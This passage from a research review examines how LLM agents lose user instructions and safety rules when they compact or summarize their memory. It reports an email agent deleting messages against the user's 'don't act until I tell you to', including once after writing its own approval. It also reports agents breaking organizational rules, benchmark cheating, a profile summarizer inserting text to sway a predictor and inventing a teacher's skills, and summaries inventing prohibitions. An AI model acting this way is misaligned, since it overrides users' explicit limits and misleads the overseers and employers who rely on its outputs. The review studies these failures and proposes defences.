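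They also prove that if no rewrite loses more than ε bits of information about the answers, t rewrites lose at most t × ε. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that errors will grow faster than the number of rewrites, because a mistake in one summary also misleads the next. Both can be true, since a rewrite that starts from a bad memory may lose more information, which would make ε larger. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives some evidence that accuracy falls with repeated rewriting. On 33 tasks that a model could solve without memory, its average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of rewriting its notes and 38.5% after ten.

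Even a trained memory can lose information very quickly. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, studied agents that use websites and rewrite their memory after every step. When a website tool rejected an action, they tracked how long the feedback stayed in memory:

| Steps after the error | Runs that still had the feedback in memory |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 25.6% |
| 3 | 7.5% |
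| 4 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

Some of this forgetting is harmless, because an agent that has moved on may not need an old error message. But the agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for agents that could only add to their memory. The agents that rewrote their memory also lost facts. One had to list the reviewers who praised a product's fingerprint resistance. It recorded the first, found the second further down the page, and lost the first when it rewrote its memory.

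With a 9-billion-parameter model, adding without deleting raised the share of completed tasks from 32.8% to 36.9%, but it removed the fixed limit on memory size. By step 30, the agent's prompt had grown to 7,400 tokens, compared with 4,000 with rewriting and 90,000 with the full history. Savadikar and colleagues got most of the same gain by giving the rewriting agent better training examples, which raised its completion rate to 35.6%, so the loss isn't inherent in rewriting.

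The task is much easier when the summarizer has the question. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MemAgent*, trained a summarizer that is given the question and rewrites a 1,024-token memory as it reads. With a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only from 81.3% on texts of 7,000 tokens to 71.9% on texts of 3.5 million. Placing key facts at the start did not consistently hurt performance, which also held up with memories of 256 to 4,096 tokens. The summarizer had to carry only a few relevant facts through the rewrites. On the scientific papers, where the questions come last, Jeong and colleagues' version of MemAgent scored 52.9%, well below MaxIM.

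Retaining more facts doesn't guarantee better answers. A variant of MaxIM trained on the two added rewards, without any reward for correct answers, ended with 63.4 supported claims in its memory, compared with 54.0 for the full version. But it scored only 50.3% on the questions, compared with 66.4%. The variant had filled its memory with accurate details that the questions seldom required, and because both versions had the same token limit, many of its omissions were culpable.

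### When prediction rewards invention

Rewarding a memory only for predicting answers creates a different problem, because the answers take up a small part of the budget and the reward doesn't depend on what fills the rest. A memory of the water notice could include the correct shut-off time along with a made-up cause, such as a burst pipe. The made-up cause wouldn't lower the reward if no question covered it. Jeong and colleagues added the support reward to discourage this.

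The danger barely appeared on scientific papers. Without the support reward, 0.6% of the claims in the final memory contradicted the paper, compared with 1.1% for full MaxIM. The problem was more visible in conversations, where the summarizer had to infer what a user wanted. The summarizer kept a record of up to 1,024 tokens on the user's goals, preferences and mood. An assistant saw this record, the previous exchange and the latest message. GPT-4.1 rated the simulated users' satisfaction from 1 to 10. Without a record, the average rating was 8.58.

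| Training of the summarizer | Claims contradicting the conversation | Accuracy of the record (1–10) | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 11.0% | 8.32 | −0.09 |
| Task reward | 7.0% | 8.79 | −0.30 |
| Task and prediction rewards | 6.5% | 8.76 | −0.18 |
| Prediction and support rewards | 10.5% | 8.33 | 0.00 |
| All three (MaxIM) | 4.3% | 9.00 | +0.05 |

Adding the support reward to the task and prediction rewards cut contradictions from 6.5% to 4.3%, but the support reward didn't prevent them when there was no task reward. No summarizer was trained on the prediction reward alone, so the table doesn't include a direct test of the predicted failure.

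The assistant did slightly worse with most of the records than with no record. Jeong and colleagues blame false assumptions about the user, but the contradiction rates don't fit that explanation well. Prompting produced the most contradictions, yet it lowered satisfaction less than the task reward did. Errors partway through a conversation may have mattered more than those in the final record. MaxIM's gain of 0.05 is too small to count as an improvement, but in conversations that lasted at least ten turns when the assistant had no record, MaxIM raised the rating for remembering preferences by 0.30.

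*Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found a clearer case of a memory being worse than none. Its summaries often kept a wrong conclusion and dropped the rule needed to correct it. The model reading them repeated the wrong value in up to 39% of trials, while a model with an empty memory always declined to answer.

### User profiles and easier questions

In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used prediction rewards at LinkedIn. Their summarizer condenses about 5,000 tokens on a member's career and job searches into a short profile. A frozen model then reads the profile and either predicts whether the member applied for a particular job or ranks five jobs by likely interest.

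With no limit on length, the profiles grew so quickly that the researchers stopped training early. They then subtracted 0.00001 × (length − 150)² from the reward for profiles longer than 150 tokens. A 250-token profile loses 0.1 points, while a 466-token profile loses one point, as much as a correct prediction earns. Profile lengths settled at around 150 tokens.

The ranking task produced shorter and less detailed profiles, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the task being easier. If the five jobs include a graphic designer and a software engineer, knowing that the member works in product management may be enough to rank them. Deciding whether the member would apply for a particular product job takes more detail. Ranking gives less reason to use the available length, so a length curve based on it would probably flatten sooner. Profiles from the yes-or-no task were also more useful to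 LinkedIn's own prediction model, although that model was built for a similar yes-or-no task.

Rewarding the frozen model's confidence instead of its final answer led to a cruder shortcut. The profiles focused on recent job searches and neglected the rest of the member's background. One included the statement that "the relevance score for these job types is extremely high", which is an attempt to influence the prediction rather than a fact about the member.

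Some profiles included ranked lists of jobs that the member might like, without clear support in the source. The lists always appeared as a separate paragraph, so the researchers deducted a point for any profile with more than one paragraph. That rule doesn't catch inventions within a paragraph. The summarizer added leadership, public speaking and proficiency in Microsoft Office to the profile of a teacher whose record contained only a current role and education. Arora and colleagues regard such guesses as useful when a member has provided little information. The guesses may well improve predictions, but an employer reading the profile couldn't tell them from skills the member had listed.

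## Instructions lost when agents summarize their own history

An agent's history contains instructions as well as facts, and an agent that loses an instruction may do what the user told it not to do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with an email assistant in *Lost in Context Compaction*, after a report that an AI agent had deleted messages from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta.

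The assistant ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. It had an inbox of 460 messages and tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the model compacted it. A scripted user then sent short messages such as "Continue" and never approved a deletion.

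Before compaction, the assistant deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted email in 30 of them, and in 28 of those 30 the summary no longer contained the instruction. The researchers then reran the sessions from the same summaries, with the user repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions in which the assistant deleted email fell to 13.

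The 100 sessions branch from only 20 histories, each summarized once and continued with five different messages, so they are weaker evidence than 100 separate runs. Only five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction, even though the summary prompt had a heading for constraints and preferences. The assistant deleted email in 8% of the sessions that continued from those five summaries and in 37% of the rest.

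Repeating the instruction didn't always stop the assistant. In one of the 13 failures, it itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### How many instructions survive

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 standing instructions, one at a time, into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. The instructions included drafting emails without sending them and using metric units. Most of the histories had about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries were on average 182 times shorter. The summaries retained only 17% of the instructions.

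Most of the summarizers were language models, whose summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens. An instruction takes perhaps 20, so there was room to include it. Summary length hardly depended on the length of the history. One model averaged 672 tokens for histories of 10,000 tokens and 857 for those of 100,000. In effect, each summary had a fixed limit, so a longer history left less room for each detail. On the tool-use histories, the best survival rate for instructions fell from about 90% at 10,000 tokens to 36% at 100,000.

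An instruction's position also affected whether it survived. One summarizer kept 36% of the instructions in the first user message of a tool-use history, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the latest message. Users who state their rules at the start would therefore lose more of them with this summarizer than users who state them later.

The results varied widely between settings. With one prompt, GPT-5.4 mini kept 98% of the instructions in research histories but only 7% of those in chats. The researchers also tested summarizers on 126 instructions that people had written in real software issues, and none kept more than 29%.

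Keeping the full history wasn't reliable either. In a test with two possible answers, a model that could read the full history followed the instruction 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the kind of history. When the researchers put the instruction directly after a summary instead, the model followed it 94% to 98% of the time.

### Rules and other content under the same limit

These low survival rates could mean that the summaries lost most content of every kind. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compared rules with other content from the same source, using 50 configurations (files that tell an AI agent how to work). A classifier sorted the contents into safety rules, procedures (such as commands to run), beliefs about the project, preferences, and records of past events.

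The researchers tested ten ways of shortening the files. In four of them, a language model had to meet the length limit while keeping every safety rule and command word for word. Simpler methods kept only the beginning or end of a file, or deleted tokens or whole items. MaRS-FL, their version of an earlier method, scores all items on a single scale and keeps the most valuable set. Their own method, TypeCompact, copies rules and procedures first and fits the rest into the remaining space.

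The table shows the share of rules kept, followed by the share of procedures, for 20 of the configurations:

| Method | Cut to 50% | Cut to 25% | Cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48%, 77% | 29%, 62% | 16%, 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45%, 81% | 26%, 68% | 17%, 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53%, 83% | 39%, 65% | 24%, 54% |
| MaRS-FL | 99%, 89% | 75%, 61% | 43%, 22% |
| TypeCompact | 100%, 92% | 95%, 71% | 80%, 47% |

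In summaries half the original length, the language models lost about half of the rules but only about a fifth of the procedures. Some of that loss may come from the test itself. The researchers cut off any text beyond the budget before scoring, so a model that wrote too much and put the rules last would have lost them.

TypeCompact's 100% also doesn't account for rules that the classifier missed, because TypeCompact copies the items the classifier labels as rules and the score counts only those items. The scoring was also lenient because it looked for key words, which can survive when an important qualifier is lost. Two people who checked a sample lowered TypeCompact's survival rate from 91% to 86%, and the rate for keeping only the end of the file from 65% to 50%.

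Repeated compaction made the losses much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Claude Code's compaction prompt, kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five. Each round aimed to halve the text. If the halvings compounded, only 3% of the original length would remain after five rounds, and the shrinking budget would explain much of the fall. But the later limits may not have been that tight, because TypeCompact kept 96% of the rules after five rounds and only 80% in a single cut to a tenth of the original length.

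Zerhoudi and colleagues also tried restoring rules after compression. They used LLMLingua-2, which deletes tokens, and then searched the original for patterns such as "never" and "must not". At the three limits in this test, LLMLingua-2 alone kept 55%, 18% and 2% of the rules. Restoring the detected rules raised the figures to 83%, 65% and 60%.

### The same rule in four conditions

Compaction changes much more of an agent's context than its rules, so a violation afterward could have a cause other than a missing rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the same rules in four conditions. Each session ended with a request to do something the rules prohibited, such as emailing someone outside the company or spending more than $100. The study used seven models, with 189 sessions per condition.

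| Condition | Sessions in which the agent broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule never stated | 47% |
| Rule in the full history | 0% |
| History compacted | 30% |
| History compacted, rule copied back in afterwards | 0% |

When the agents were not told the rule, they took the forbidden action about half the time. Telling them the rule prevented every violation, but compaction undid almost two thirds of that benefit.

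Chen then edited a summary directly. An agent running on the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. The choice of summarizer mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of sessions when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from summaries by DeepSeek-V4, though each figure comes from only 15 sessions.

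Cutting the summary limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rule from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The rules averaged about 47 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so a 15-word summary could hold only a shortened version and almost nothing else. The limit therefore forced many of the omissions. At 300 words there was enough room for the rule, so the summarizer was at fault for leaving it out.

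Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, but by only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing a customer's Social Security number. Omitting a rule from a summary has little effect if the agent would follow it regardless. Similarly, the Summary Loop does not reward words that its coverage model could already predict.

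### Why rules lose the competition for space

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 real coding sessions. The next summary lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can usually continue without a rule, though perhaps not correctly.

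An agent's score on a finished task may not show that its summaries lost instructions. Salle and colleagues ran agents on three benchmarks of long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether they compacted their history at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The researchers attribute this to the agents' work being saved in files, which they could read again. The rules they had to follow existed only in the history. One benchmark had three rules against cheating, and on average about one was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. The lost rules can't explain when agents started to cheat, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

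A questioner-summarizer game scored on average recall has the same weakness. Suppose the water notice also warns people not to drink tap water until the company gives the all-clear. The warning takes 20 tokens, and 2% of questions are about it. The other five facts share the remaining 98% in the old proportions: 39.2% for the shut-off time, 24.5% for the streets, 19.6% for the bottled water, 9.8% for the helpline and 4.9% for the contractor.

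If a summary loses one point for every unanswered question, the warning is the least valuable item, and the best summary leaves it out at every budget below the full 120 tokens. At 100 tokens, the best summary includes the contractor's name, omits the warning and scores 98%.

Now suppose that each unanswered question about the warning costs 50 points, because someone could fall ill. For every 100 questions, leaving out the warning costs 2 × 50 = 100 points, compared with 39.2 for the shut-off time. The warning now goes in first:

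| Budget (tokens) | Best summary at equal cost | Questions answered | Best summary at 50 times the cost | Questions answered | Cost above which the warning goes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Time | 39.2% | Warning | 2.0% | 19.6 |
| 40 | Time, streets | 63.7% | Warning, time | 41.2% | 12.25 |
| 60 | Time, streets, bottled water | 83.3% | Warning, time, streets | 65.7% | 9.8 |
| 80 | All but contractor and warning | 93.1% | All but helpline and contractor | 85.3% | 4.9 |
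| 100 | All but warning | 98.0% | All but contractor | 95.1% | 2.45 |

At 40 tokens, the warning displaces the streets, and the share of questions answered falls by 22.5 points. At 100 tokens, it displaces only the contractor, and the share falls by 2.9 points. Protecting a rule therefore lowers the share most when the budget is tight. The exact weight matters less, since any weight above 19.6 points leads to the same summaries.

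The example shows what an agent would learn if it were trained on a score based on average recall. It doesn't prove that the agents above lost rules for this reason, because nothing suggests that their developers trained them on such a score.

### Reserving space and copying rules word for word

One remedy is to reserve part of the budget for rules and copy them there unchanged. If 20 of the 40 tokens are reserved for the warning, the best summary of the water notice is the same as with the 50-point penalty, and nobody has to assign a point value to illness.

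In Chen's experiment, copying the rule back in after each compaction prevented every violation. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full history, so the copying didn't make them overcautious.

Asking the summarizer to preserve standing instructions is less effective than having a separate model collect them. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to the summarizer's prompt, the share of instructions that survived in chats rose from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another. They also had a separate small model read each user message as it arrived and add any standing instruction to a list, which they placed after the summary. The list contained 90% of the instructions in chats, 94% in tool use and 95% in research.

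Such a list can protect only the rules that the model recognizes. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" rules out a treatment but is phrased as a fact. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in this style, and GPT-5.4 mini recognized 62% of them. A search for fixed patterns found none of them. Asking the model instead whether deleting the sentence could make some action unsafe raised the figure to 90%. About half of 564 safety sentences from US drug labels were also phrased as statements of fact.

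A detector can also miss rules that are outside the text it checks. The small model in Wang and colleagues' system extracts rules only from user messages, so it would miss one in a company document that the agent opened. CompactionRL, by Li and colleagues, gives the summarizer the original task at every compaction, which helps with rules stated there but not with rules the user adds later. Chen notes that copying works only for rules that someone can quote, which excludes rules that are only implied.

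Reserving space for rules and procedures leaves less for beliefs and preferences. At half the original length, TypeCompact kept every detected rule and procedure but only 50% of beliefs and 51% of preferences. Three simpler methods kept 64% to 75% of beliefs and 63% to 78% of preferences. In a test with airline customer service, agents completed 34% of tasks with the full policy, 26% with TypeCompact's version and 15% with a version that had its end cut off. The test was too small to establish that TypeCompact's version was worse than the full policy.

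Sometimes the rules alone exceed the budget. TypeCompact then reports that no safe summary exists, and someone has to raise the limit or divide the material. A rule to block 15,000 web addresses, the number used in the membership experiment, would have this problem.

Copied rules can also become outdated. Wang and colleagues' system adds instructions to its list but has no step for removing them. If the email assistant's user later approved the deletions, the old instruction would still appear after every summary.

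### Weighting questions by harm

Training can instead penalize the summarizer more heavily for omissions that could do more harm. This creates an incentive to find rules that no pattern would detect, and the summarizer can learn to state them briefly. None of the experiments above trained a summarizer this way, so it is unclear how well it would work.

Comparing MaRS-FL with TypeCompact gives a rough idea of the difference between valuing rules highly and reserving space for them. MaRS-FL kept almost as many rules as TypeCompact when the limit was half the original length, but at a tenth it kept only 43%, compared with TypeCompact's 80%. When rules and ordinary content are scored on the same scale, enough ordinary content can still outweigh a rule.

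Setting the weights is also harder than marking facts as vital, as TREC's assessors did, because it requires estimating how much harm each omission could do.

Rare questions with large penalties also make training erratic. If the questioner asks 30 random questions about a summary of the water notice, there is a 55% chance that none is about the warning. A summary that omits the warning then gets no penalty, while a similar summary that gets one such question loses 50 points. Training is steadier if just over half of the questions (100 ÷ 198) are about the warning and every miss counts equally. On average, this ranks summaries in the same order.

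The question's wording can also give the answerer a hint that a real household wouldn't get, for example by asking whether the notice mentions drinking water. Chen's sessions avoid this by ending with an ordinary request that the rule happens to forbid.

If only violations carry a heavy penalty, the summarizer could avoid it by inventing prohibitions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies rules that agents include in their own summaries without support from the history. A harm-weighted questioner should therefore include permitted requests and deduct points when the agent refuses them. Invented approvals are also dangerous, so one of the paper's prompts requires the exact answer the agent received to each request for approval, or "none".

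### Keeping the full record for lookup

An agent can also save its complete history to a file and continue from a summary that says where the file is. This uses almost none of the budget, and the agent can look up the exact wording when needed. But when Salle and colleagues tried it, task scores were no better than with ordinary summaries. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 38% to about 24%.

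Agents may not look up what they have forgotten. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) restarted one coding session many times from just before its first compaction, when the agent had chosen an approach but hadn't built anything. Their own method keeps the user's messages and the agent's visible text word for word, removes the agent's reasoning and tool output, and provides a lookup tool. With this method, the agent stuck to its approach in 24 of 35 runs, compared with 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary and all 15 runs without compaction.

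Most of the agent's 37 lookups were for old tool output. Only eight were about the design or earlier decisions, and six of those returned the original plan. When the researchers removed the text explaining what was missing and how to recover it, the agent again made 37 lookups, but none were about the design or earlier decisions.

In this single case, the agent forgot its own plan rather than a rule from the user, but a lost prohibition is probably even harder to recover by lookup. An agent has a reason to search for an old error message when its task requires one, but an unfinished inbox gives it no reason to search for a forgotten instruction such as "don't act until I tell you to." Lookup therefore suits details better than rules, unless the system automatically checks the record before risky actions such as deleting email.
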